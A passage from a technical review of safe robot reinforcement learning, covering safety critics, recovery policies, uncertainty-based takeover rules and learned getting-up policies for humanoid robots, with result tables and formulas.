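|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | up to 2 steps from it | nowhere |
| 0.95 | up to 4 steps from it | up to 2 steps from it |
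| 0.99 | up to 9 steps from it | up to 7 steps from it |
| 1 | everywhere | everywhere |

For a competent policy, which can always turn back, only the last step into the wall is dangerous. With a discount of 0.99, at most distances where the critic blocks one move, it also blocks the other, so it no longer indicates which way is safe. With a discount of 1, the risk is 1 everywhere, because a robot that wanders at random will eventually hit the wall.

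This may partly explain why high risk estimates spread so widely when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount too far. Even if the critic estimates the random policy's risk without error, the zone will still be far too large.

### Why an oversized zone may persist

Missed dangers tend to correct themselves, but only after the robot has carried out the action and violated the constraint. The violation is stored as a transition with a cost of 1, which raises the critic's risk estimate. False alarms aren't corrected this way, because when the critic blocks an action, the recovery buffer stores the recovery policy's action instead, and the critic gets no new evidence about the blocked one.

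Suppose driving through a gap between two obstacles has a true risk of 0.05, but the critic's estimate is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3. A single safe pass would start to lower the estimate, but the recovery policy always takes over first, so the estimate could still be 0.4 after thousands of attempts. If the true risk were 0.4 and the estimate 0.05, the robot would probably collide within a few passes, and the estimate would rise.

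The task policy also gradually stops proposing the gap, because in the task buffer, proposing it only leads to a detour. Even if the critic's estimate later falls below the threshold, the robot may still try the gap only when the task policy's random exploration suggests it.

An oversized zone can still shrink. The original recordings stay in the training data and may include safe passes through the zone. Safe experience just outside the zone also lowers the risk estimates for similar actions just inside it, so the zone can shrink from the edge. The target for an old transition uses the action that the current policy would take next, so a safer policy lowers the estimate without any new data. How quickly the zone shrinks depends on how well the network generalises, and these effects are weakest deep inside a large zone.

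The experiments fit this account but did not test it in isolation. When Srinivasan and colleagues trained a four-legged robot at a faster target speed, it earned significantly more reward if the critic kept learning than if the critic was frozen. They attribute the gain to a less pessimistic critic. Zhang and colleagues' DEA-RRL avoids the problem by evaluating only the recovery policy, and they found that takeovers were much more frequent throughout training with their Recovery RL variant than with DEA-RRL.

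### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. Mootz and colleagues measured this tradeoff for several filters. The table shows the share of safe actions each filter refuses when it accepts a given share of dangerous ones.

| Dangerous actions accepted (target) | World model's latent states | Separate safety encoder | Exact state of ball and block |
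|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% | 60% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% | 26% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The better encoder makes the most difference when the designer tolerates very few misses. At 20 per cent, the three filters are practically equal.

Filters that refuse similar shares of safe actions can differ widely in how much they hinder the task. At the 2 per cent setting, the filter with the exact state refused 26 per cent of safe actions, and the filter with the world model's latent states refused 30 per cent. Yet the ball reached 74 per cent of the reachable goals with the exact state and 39 per cent with the latent states. With the latent states, time ran out before the ball reached the goal or touched anything in 61 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent with the exact state.

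Mootz and colleagues measured refusals on random actions, whereas the planner proposes actions that lead to the goal. A false alarm in a corridor that the ball must pass through hinders the task much more than one in a corner. The filter also brakes whenever it refuses an action, and an unchanged planner may well propose a similar action again.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL with a model-based recovery policy tolerated a range of thresholds on Object Extraction. They compared the numbers of successes and violations at the end of training, averaged over 10 runs for each setting. Three other methods, including a Lagrangian one, were more sensitive to their penalty λ.

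The discount and threshold were tuned for Recovery RL and then reused for the other methods, although λ was tuned separately for each. The comparison may therefore favour Recovery RL somewhat, and it covers only one task.

The formula for the zone's reach may explain why the threshold matters less than the discount. At this task's discount of 0.85, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 makes the zone start eight steps before an inevitable collision instead of six. Raising the discount to 0.99 while keeping the threshold at 0.35 makes it start 104 steps before.

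Shithil and Liu also found that their USB robot's success rate changed by less than 5 per cent when they raised and lowered both of the system's thresholds, for risk and uncertainty, by 20 per cent. For the risk threshold, this moves the start of the zone from 42 steps before a certain failure to 24 or 65. They do not report how the test affected the number of unsafe events, which a higher threshold would be more likely to change.

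### What a detection rate means in practice

Shithil and Liu also tested how well a standard critic, trained with the SQRL objective, separates failing trajectories from safe ones. The tasks were pulling the middle block out of a stack (Block Plucking), carrying a square nut to a peg and fitting it on (Transport Nut), and plugging in the USB connector. They tested the critic on each task under familiar conditions and again after changing the scene, for example by adding distracting objects or rearranging the cable. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100 trajectories, 10 of which would fail without intervention.

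| Task and conditions | Failing trajectories caught | Safe trajectories cleared | Caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking, familiar | 77% | 93% | 8 | 6 |
| Block Plucking, changed | 61% | 71% | 6 | 26 |
| Transport Nut, familiar | 23% | 81% | 2 | 17 |
| Transport Nut, changed | 38% | 59% | 4 | 37 |
| USB insertion, familiar | 58% | 81% | 6 | 17 |
| USB insertion, changed | 51% | 65% | 5 | 32 |

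On Transport Nut under familiar conditions, the critic raises about 19 alarms, of which 2 are correct. The other 8 failures go ahead without a takeover. Trajectories with an alarm fail 12 per cent of the time, and those without one fail 10 per cent of the time. Raising 19 alarms at random would also catch about 2 of the 10 failures. The critic clears 81 per cent of safe trajectories, mostly because it seldom raises an alarm. Shithil and Liu consider this task the hardest of the three because the robot can fail while grasping the nut, carrying it or fitting it.

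The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails. If 50 of the 100 trajectories were going to fail, the same critic would catch 11 or 12 of them and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be correct. As the task policy improves and failures become rarer, a larger share of the takeovers is unnecessary, even if the critic gets no worse.

With these critics, changing the scene increased false alarms by 16 to 22 percentage points in all three tasks, leading to more unnecessary interventions. Missed failures increased in two tasks but decreased on Transport Nut.

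Clearing whole trajectories requires a very low error rate at each step. A USB attempt lasts up to 120 steps. If one flagged step counts as an alarm and errors are independent, clearing 81 per cent of safe attempts allows only about one falsely flagged step in 570. Real errors probably come in clusters, so the allowable rate per step may be higher.

A critic this weak did not make training on Transport Nut less safe. Shithil and Liu combined it with a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations and counted 358 unsafe events during training, compared with 450 for SERL, a robot-learning system that ran without recovery. The final success rate was also higher, at 61 per cent compared with 52. They did not test why. The demonstrated movements may lead to safer positions even when the recovery policy takes over at a poorly chosen moment, in which case a false alarm would do little more than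 cause a detour.

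## Safety critics that allow for their own errors

On Transport Nut, the standard critic did about as well as random alarms. Researchers have tried to make takeovers depend less on a single network's estimate. Some deliberately raise the estimate or change the equation behind it. Others adapt the critic to a robot whose dynamics have changed, or hand over control when too little data supports the estimate.

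### The higher of two estimates

Shithil and Liu, like Thananjeyan and colleagues, use the higher of two critics' risk estimates, so that an underestimate by one critic is less likely to let a dangerous action through. Suppose each critic independently rates 10 per cent of dangerous actions as safe. The pair then lets through only 1 per cent of dangerous actions. But if each critic also independently rates 10 per cent of safe actions as dangerous, the pair rejects 19 per cent of safe actions.

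Two safety critics trained on the same recordings are not independent, so both may be wrong in the same direction in situations the recordings don't cover. Using two critics mainly reduces the errors that come from random starting weights and noisy updates. Shithil and Liu's experiments do not separate the effect of the second critic from that of the rest of their system.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

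Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate risk, using a technique from offline reinforcement learning called conservative Q-learning (CQL). The critic minimises

w · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

where y is the usual Bellman target and w sets the strength of the overestimate. The first part lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions that the current policy π would choose. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the minimum would be

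Q(s, a) = y + w · (π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1)

where π_data(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that were a. With w = 0.5, an action that makes up 10 per cent of the recordings but 15 per cent of the policy's choices gets an extra 0.25. An action that the policy chooses less often than the recordings did gets a lower estimate. The adjustment is never negative on average over the policy's own choices, but the critic can still underestimate the risk of a rarely chosen action.

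As in SQRL, the agent has no recovery policy. It redraws any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂), where χ is the probability of failure that the designer tolerates and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With the paper's values of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it is negative after any round in which more than 3 per cent of attempts failed. Few estimates from a neural network will be that close to zero, so the agent probably often falls back on the action with the lowest estimate.

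Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each policy update satisfies

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from measuring the old failure rate on a limited number of attempts, and Δ is the average overestimate. The bound δ limits how far one update may move the policy, and ε_C is the largest change in average risk that the new policy causes in any state. The proof assumes that every executed action passes the threshold.

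The bound is very loose at the settings used in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · ε_C. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can only guarantee that ε_C is at most 2, so the term can be as large as 2,800, far above the maximum probability of 1. To bring the bound below χ in that case, the critic would have to overestimate risk by more than 28, which is impossible for estimates between 0 and 1. The theorem is informative only if each update changes the risk very little in every state.

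The more the critic overestimates risk, the tighter the bound, but the fewer actions pass the threshold. Without the limit of 100 draws, the robot could stop moving altogether. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

The 2020 experiments used five simulated tasks, with four training runs for each method. A point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another. The new method cut failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Constrained policy optimisation and a group of 20 critics, adapted from *Leave no Trace*, also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

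Some failures occurred even with χ set to 0. Changing w from 0.05 to 5 barely changed the results, so choosing the least risky of many sampled actions may have contributed more than the overestimate did.

In a later test, Seo and colleagues also found little benefit from overestimation alone when they trained a safety filter with CQL for their block-pulling task. With this filter, the robot failed in 33 per cent of attempts, fewer than without a filter but slightly more than with an ordinary reachability filter. A filter trained with COMBO, another conservative method, overrode 55 per cent of the robot's actions and did not lower the failure rate.

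### A critic with only two values

Discounting makes it harder to tell dead ends from safe states, but it also makes training converge. Applying the discounted equation to two different sets of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ_risk times its previous size, so repeated updates lead to a single answer.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount and allow only the values 0 and 1:

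b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′)

The indicator i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The value of b(s, a) should be 1 if the agent cannot avoid failure after taking action a, and 0 if it can. The binary Bellman operator replaces b with the right-hand side of this equation. A solution is a function that the operator leaves unchanged.

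This operator does not shrink differences, so its equation can have several solutions. One of them is b = 1 everywhere. If the critic labels every next action as doomed, the equation labels the current action as doomed too, even in a safe state.

Suppose a robot can start in either of two rooms, with no door between them and a staircase in each. The correct solution marks as safe every state from which the robot can avoid the stairs. Marking every state in one room as unsafe also solves the equation, because no action there then leads to a state marked as safe. The same is true of the other room, and of both rooms together, so the equation has four solutions, including the correct one.

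Marking only one corner of a room as safe does not solve the equation, because a state next to the corner has an action that leads into it, and the equation would give that action the value 0. Castellano and colleagues prove that, for every solution except the one that is 1 everywhere, the agent can stay inside the marked safe set forever without failing and cannot enter the set from outside. An exact solution can therefore contain false alarms but no missed dangers. MoViL avoids the smaller solutions because it starts from the largest possible set and shrinks it.

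Castellano and colleagues instead give the network examples known to be safe, such as states close to a pendulum's balance point. The agent then collects episodes, choosing at random among actions that the network classifies as safe. The algorithm uses the right-hand side of the equation to label each recorded step, and adds steps with labels of at least 0.5 to the training set as unsafe examples. It trains the network until every example is classified correctly, then recomputes the labels and repeats the training until the labels agree with the network.

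They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques. Over five training runs, it failed significantly less often than a discounted reachability critic. Its final policy was almost always safe while still choosing among many actions. The reachability critic was fully safe only at its most cautious thresholds, which allowed fewer actions.

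The theorem holds for an exact solution over all states, but the algorithm checks only the recorded steps, so a network can agree with all of them and still be wrong elsewhere. The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state. If outcomes were random, a critic that could output only 0 or 1 could not distinguish a 1 per cent risk from certain failure.

### Adapting the critic to a changed robot

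Recordings become outdated if the robot changes. For example, a movement that used to be safe can end in a fall after a battery loses voltage or a joint wears out. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a safety critic that can adapt to such a change from a small new dataset.

MESA needs recordings from several versions of the environment with different dynamics. It uses meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to retrain. For each environment i, the algorithm takes one trial step on the critic's usual loss:

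ψ_i′ = ψ − η₁ · ∇L_i(ψ)

where ψ stands for the critic's weights. It then adjusts ψ to reduce the sum of the losses L_i(ψ_i′), measured after the trial steps. The resulting weights may not fit any single environment well, but one or a few steps on new data should make them fit. When the robot's dynamics change, the system takes such steps on a small dataset from the changed robot and trains a recovery policy on the same data. It then runs Recovery RL as usual.

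The table shows how much data this took. "Old" recordings come from the earlier environments, and "new" ones from the changed environment.

| Task | Old recordings | New recordings | Violations in the new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 sets of 10,000 steps | about 100 steps | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 sets of 10,000 steps | about 200 steps | 36 |
| Balancing a longer pole | 20 sets of about 20,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 200 |
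| HalfCheetah with a disabled joint | 4 sets of about 400,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 2,400 |
| Ant with a disabled joint | 3 sets of about 400,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 11,200 |

In simulation, MESA reduced violations during later training by up to half, with similar task performance. The reduction was largest for the two robots with a disabled joint. On the navigation tasks, MESA did only slightly better than a critic trained on all the old recordings together and then updated on the new ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that the change in dynamics hardly altered which movements were safe on these tasks.

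For the walking robots, however, a "small" dataset still contained thousands of violations by the changed robot. HalfCheetah did almost as well with a quarter of the data (10,000 steps) but clearly worse with 5,000 steps. If violations were equally frequent, 10,000 steps would contain about 600, too many for most physical robots. The method is more practical for navigation, where 15 violations were enough.

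### SEVI, which also measures the evidence

In SEVI (October 2026), the critic estimates the risk of each action and how uncertain that estimate is. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from having too little data. The method follows *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), in which a network learns the parameters of a distribution over its possible answers.

The critic starts from the usual target y, a number between 0 and 1, and converts it to z = ln(y / (1 − y)), which can take any value. It treats z as a draw from a bell curve whose mean and variance are both unknown, and outputs four numbers that describe what the data imply about them. The number m is the best guess for the mean, and converting it back gives the estimated risk. The number ν acts like a count of the observations that support m. The other two, α and β, describe the variance. The epistemic uncertainty is

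u = β / (ν · (α − 1))

With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 if ν is 1, and 0.05 if ν is 10.

Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed targets under this distribution. An added penalty, |z − m| · (2ν + α), is large when the network outputs strong evidence for a wrong estimate.

The recovery policy takes over if the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. Risk and uncertainty are each taken as the higher of the estimates from two such critics. For the USB task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so an action with an estimated risk of 0.2 causes a takeover if its uncertainty is 0.5. The researchers calibrated both thresholds on 100 held-out attempts per task before online training and kept them fixed. Changing both thresholds by 20 per cent altered the success rate by less than 8 per cent on Block Plucking and less than 9 per cent on Transport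 Nut.

The recovery policy learned from 150 human demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real robot, all starting near failure. Its training algorithm, TD3+BC, combines imitation with maximizing a reward, here the negative of the estimated risk. This reward does not include the uncertainty, so only imitation keeps the recovery policy near familiar movements. SEVI stores the executed action for training the task policy, whereas Recovery RL relabels it with the proposed action. SEVI's task policy also learns from 50 successful demonstrations, which may make relabelling less important.

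### Detection accuracy when conditions change

Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with the SQRL-style critic and two standard ways to estimate uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and an ensemble trains several networks separately. Both treat disagreement between the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failing attempts caught and the share of safe attempts cleared. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column gives SEVI's two shares.

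| Task and conditions | SQRL-style critic | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI, risk only | SEVI | SEVI: caught; cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking, familiar | 85% | 82% | 90% | 83% | 93% | 92%; 94% |
| Block Plucking, changed | 66% | 69% | 74% | 66% | 80% | 73%; 88% |
| Transport Nut, familiar | 52% | 59% | 64% | 52% | 75% | 66%; 83% |
| Transport Nut, changed | 49% | 54% | 59% | 46% | 65% | 48%; 83% |
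| USB insertion, familiar | 70% | 73% | 79% | 66% | 84% | 82%; 86% |
| USB insertion, changed | 58% | 58% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 57%; 91% |

SEVI scored highest in every row, but its risk estimate alone was no better than the SQRL-style critic's, so the improvement comes from the uncertainty signal. In changed conditions, SEVI still missed 43 per cent of failing USB attempts and 52 per cent of failing Transport Nut attempts.

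SEVI needs only one pass through the network, which took 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with 8.2 for the ensemble. Actions in the USB task were 100 milliseconds apart, so speed was not a strong reason to avoid an ensemble there. But the ensemble was less accurate and, on the two tasks where the researchers timed detection, slower to detect failures.

The researchers also trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 attempts from one region of the USB task where failures occur. The critic's uncertainty on 50 held-out attempts fell steadily with more training data.

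### Risk, uncertainty or both

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI with takeovers triggered by risk alone, by uncertainty alone, or by either. Compared with risk alone, triggering on either reduced unsafe events by 34 per cent on Block Plucking, 14 per cent on Transport Nut and 53 per cent on USB insertion. The success rate rose by 4 percentage points on Block Plucking and 17 on USB insertion.

Across all three tasks, the combined rule had 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1 per cent fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone therefore had about 11 per cent more unsafe events than risk alone, which makes sense because it would not block an action that is familiar but dangerous.

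On the USB task, the combined rule improved success with both recovery behaviours the researchers tested, one for a connector that hits something and one for a connector that gets stuck. It raised the success rate from 64 to 82 per cent with one and to 83 per cent with the other.

A rule with two triggers will usually take over more often than a rule with only one of them. Part of the gain might have come from these extra takeovers, which a lower risk threshold would also have produced. But more takeovers alone would not obviously explain the higher success rate, since unnecessary ones tend to slow the task down.

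### How far to trust an uncertainty estimate

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) conclude that evidential regression is a heuristic and does not measure uncertainty exactly. SEVI's formulas show part of the problem. The main training loss depends on ν and β only through β · (1 + ν) / ν. With α = 3, the pair ν = 1 and β = 1 gives the same loss as ν = 10 and β = 1.82. The uncertainty is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, so with the USB threshold of 0.45, only the first causes a takeover. The added penalty determines which pair the network learns, so the uncertainty depends on how strongly the designer weights that penalty.

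Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested this kind of method by comparing its uncertainty estimates with how much an ordinary network's predictions varied when retrained on 100 fresh samples of the data. The evidential uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no data. They conclude that the values are useful only for comparison, because a higher value suggests a less familiar input but the number itself has no fixed meaning.

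A takeover rule may only need unfamiliar actions to reliably get higher values, since 100 test attempts are then enough to find a useful threshold. The threshold depends on the trained network and its penalty weight, so a designer who changes either would have to calibrate it again. Another problem is specific to critics, whose targets are mostly estimates themselves. A critic can therefore accumulate evidence for a wrong estimate that its target network keeps producing.

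Other uncertainty methods have problems too. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks can collapse when the model is large, and sometimes when there is little training data. A takeover rule needs uncertainty to stay high when data are scarce. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that evidential methods often fail to reduce their uncertainty as data accumulate. SEVI's critic did reduce its uncertainty with more data in the one region where Shithil and Liu tested this.

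*SHAPO* (2026) applies caution to the policy's updates instead of the critic. Each update accounts for possible unreliability in the policy's weights where the current policy has gathered little data. In simulation, adding this to several on-policy methods reduced total failures and made very high-cost episodes rarer.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

In SEVI, uncertainty decides when the recovery policy takes over, but not what it does. The latent safety filter that Seo and colleagues built uses uncertainty for both, because it treats a very uncertain step as a failure. The score of each predicted state is

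min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is negative for recognised failures, u is the uncertainty of the step that led to the state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant.

Uncertainty has to be measured for the step, including the action, rather than for the predicted state alone, because a world model often turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking one. In a driving test where the training data never entered the forbidden region, the safety filter recognised 56 per cent of unsafe states when the uncertainty detector used only predicted states, and 87 per cent when it also used the action.

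Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks, each of which predicts the next state as a bell curve. They compute the entropy, a measure of spread, of the combined prediction and subtract the average entropy of the separate ones. The difference is zero when all the networks predict the same wide spread, which means the outcome is random but well understood, and large when each network confidently predicts something different. On the block-pulling task, a simpler measure based on how much the networks' average predictions varied led to failure in 18 per cent of attempts instead of 20, but 28 per cent ran out of time, compared with 8 per cent.

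The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. In the driving test, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones at the calibrated value. Raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43 per cent, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised to 85 per cent.

Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold ε by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For each held-out recording, they find the uncertainty level that all but a small allowed share of its steps stay below. They set ε to one of the highest of these levels. With 99 recordings and an allowed error of 5 per cent, ε is the 95th smallest. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 95 per cent chance of having no more than the allowed share of its steps above ε.

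This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit missed dangers, since the calibration data contain no unfamiliar steps. It also assumes that new attempts resemble the held-out ones, but a task policy that is still learning keeps changing what the robot does.

Seo and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. The training data contained 720 attempts, 90 of which failed. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, the filter prevented more collapses than a version that did not account for uncertainty. Shithil and Liu did not compare their method with this filter, so it is not clear which works better.

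### What remains without a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that a robot will never violate a constraint. Shithil and Liu acknowledge this for SEVI, because both its critic and its recovery policy learn from limited data. Seo and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantee covers only the uncertainty threshold and not the whole filter, whose safety value comes from approximate reinforcement learning. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. The prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong, and the filter then does not intervene because the uncertainty is low.

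A more accurate critic also cannot make up for an unreliable recovery policy, such as the Ant controller that Daneshmand and colleagues trained.

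## Teaching legged robots to get up after a fall

Safety critics and recovery policies mostly act before a failure, but legged robots also need a way to recover afterwards because no balance controller prevents every fall. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and 25 of those falls required human help. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong et al., 2025) cites these figures as a reason to teach humanoid robots to get up by themselves.

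### Why getting up is harder than walking

He and colleagues started with the standard method for teaching robots to walk, which trains a policy by trial and error in simulation and then copies it to the robot, but they soon found that it was not enough. Walking repeats a left-right cycle, which designers often build into the training. Getting up has no such cycle, and the policy has to work out the order in which the hands, knees, hips and feet should touch the ground.

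A walking robot normally touches the ground only with its feet, so a simulator can represent the rest of the body crudely and take larger time steps. A fallen robot may need to push off with any part of its body, so He et al. simulated the full body shape at 1,000 steps per second. A policy trained with a simplified shape got up in 94 per cent of simulated attempts, but on a real robot it failed all five attempts on flat ground.

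The reward also arrives late. A walking policy gets feedback on its speed within a few dozen simulation steps. A robot that is getting up may have to tilt its torso down for seconds before raising it, so the right movements look like mistakes at first.

High forces are another problem. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, describe how a humanoid with strong motors and wide joint ranges learns from rewards alone to hit the ground violently and bounce up. A simulated robot can do this thousands of times without breaking.

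### From stored postures to learned recovery

In 1998, Morimoto and Doya used reinforcement learning to teach a robot with three links and two joints to stand up in a vertical plane. A high-level policy chose intermediate postures as subgoals. They showed the behaviour on a real robot in 2001. For human-sized robots, engineers long preferred to specify the motion themselves, storing a set of postures between lying and standing so that the robot could move from one to the next. Some commercial humanoids still replay a fixed sequence, which can fail when the robot lands in a posture the engineers did not foresee.

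Learned recovery worked earlier on four-legged robots, which have a wider and more stable base. In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter trained three neural networks for separate behaviours and a fourth to choose between them. With this controller, ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with 12 joints, got up from arbitrary fallen postures in under five seconds and succeeded in more than 97 per cent of over 100 tests. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) presents a policy for varied terrain that runs on several quadruped models.

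In 2022, Tao and colleagues taught animated human characters to get up without using example motions. Their method does not have to stay within the limits of real motors, and it served as a baseline for He and colleagues.

### Finding a motion, then making it safe to use

HumanUP, a system by He and colleagues, uses one policy to roll the robot from its front onto its back and another to get it up from its back. Training each policy takes two stages.

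The first stage of training is meant to find any motion that works. The robot starts from one standard lying posture, with a simplified body shape and weak penalties for jerky or forceful movement. When learning to get up, it is rewarded for the height of its head and body, every gain in height, standing on its feet and putting more force through them. Another term encourages similar actions on the left and right sides without requiring them. When learning to roll over, its task reward depends only on how close it is to facing upwards. The resulting get-up motion takes less than a second, which is too fast for a real robot.

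The second stage stretches this motion to eight seconds and trains a new policy to follow it. The policy earns reward at every step for matching the joint angles and the height or orientation of the head, so it does not have to discover the motion itself. Training also becomes more realistic, with the full body shape, strong penalties, varied terrain and random starting postures. To generate the postures, He and colleagues dropped the simulated robot from half a metre with random joint angles and let it settle for ten seconds. They collected 20,000 postures on the back and 20,000 on the front, and kept half of each for testing.

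The table shows success rates in simulation on the test postures. The last column gives action jitter, a measure of how abruptly the commands change, when the robot gets up from its back.

| Version | Getting up from the back | Rolling over | Getting up from the front | Action jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.56 |
| Simplified body shape in both stages | 94% | 88% | 90% | 0.71 |
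| Left and right sides forced to mirror each other | 85% | 76% | 67% | 0.97 |
| One starting posture throughout | 65% | 37% | 30% | 0.75 |
| First stage only | 25% | 43% | 28% | 13.70 |
| Method of Tao and colleagues | 93% | none | 99% | 5.39 |

Tao's method got the simulated robot up from the front more often than HumanUP did, but its commands were far too jerky for a real robot, and the simulated robot kept jumping after it stood up. HumanUP's first stage scored low on its own, partly because it was trained from a single posture. When He and colleagues trained a policy in a single stage, with all the penalties and variations applied from the start, it never learned to get up.

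### HumanUP on the Unitree G1

He and colleagues tested HumanUP on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. They ran the tests on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope of about 10 degrees and a snowfield. Across all six terrains, HumanUP got the robot up from its back in 78.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 41.7 per cent for the manufacturer's controller. HumanUP also rolled the robot from its front onto its back in 98.3 per cent of attempts, which the manufacturer's controller cannot do. A robot that falls on its front needs both the rolling policy and the getting-up policy, so it would get up about 77 per cent of the time if their failures are independent.

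The manufacturer's controller worked on firm, flat concrete. With it, the robot's arms caught between bumps on brick and tiles, and the robot could not squat on the slope and slipped on snow. HumanUP's failures on the slope and the snow came from unstable foot placement and slipping.

With HumanUP, the robot also got up in about 6 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for the manufacturer's controller, and put less strain on its arms. The manufacturer's controller uses the hands to push up the torso, which heated the arm motors considerably. HumanUP relied more on the leg motors, whose torque limit is more than three times that of the arm motors.

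### Several critics and a helping force

Huang and colleagues trained their system, HoST, in a single stage, without a discovered motion to follow. HoST uses the height of the robot's base to divide the task into righting the body (below 0.45 metres), rising (0.45 to 0.65 metres) and standing (above 0.65 metres), with different rewards for each. The rewards fall into four groups, for the task itself, the style of the motion, the limits on effort and jerkiness, and the behaviour after standing up.

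Each group has its own critic. A critic yields an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. HoST combines the four as

A = Σ wᵢ · (Aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of group i's advantages in the current batch, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the task advantages typically vary by 10 and the style advantages by 0.1. In a plain sum, the task would drown out the style. After division by σᵢ, both vary by about 1, and the weights alone determine their influence.

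With four critics, the simulated robot stood up in 94 to almost 100 per cent of attempts on flat ground, on a platform, against a wall and on a slope. With one critic and the same rewards, it never stood up in any of these settings. Huang and colleagues may have chosen weights that suit four critics better than one, so this result does not show that getting up always requires several critics. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a larger humanoid to walk, run and get up with a single critic, although they standardised the advantages separately for upright and fallen states.

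HoST also pulls the simulated robot upwards early in training. The force starts at 200 newtons, about 58 per cent of the G1's weight, and acts only once the trunk is nearly vertical. Each time the robot ends an attempt with its head high enough, the force drops by 20 newtons, until the robot stands up unaided. A limit on the size of each action tightens under the same condition, so the robot can explore with large movements at first but has to use gentler ones later in training.

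Without the force, the robot learned to stand up only from the platform, which already supports its trunk. Fu and colleagues tested the idea on a 64.5-kilogram robot by pulling its head upwards. Without help, success first passed 80 per cent after about 16,900 training iterations. With an initial force of 400 newtons, the robot no longer needed help after about 1,900 iterations, and its final success rate was 95.5 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent without help. When the force started at 600 newtons, the robot received help for longer and its final rate was 92 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences in the final rates may be due to chance, but the difference in speed is large.

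On a real G1 robot, HoST stood up in all 20 attempts, five on each of four types of terrain. A version trained without a penalty for taking different actions in neighbouring states succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and failed every time on the slope. HoST handled loads of 4 to 10 kilograms in every attempt and 12 kilograms in two of three. Training on face-down and face-up postures together made performance worse because the two require different motions.

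### Speed and effort

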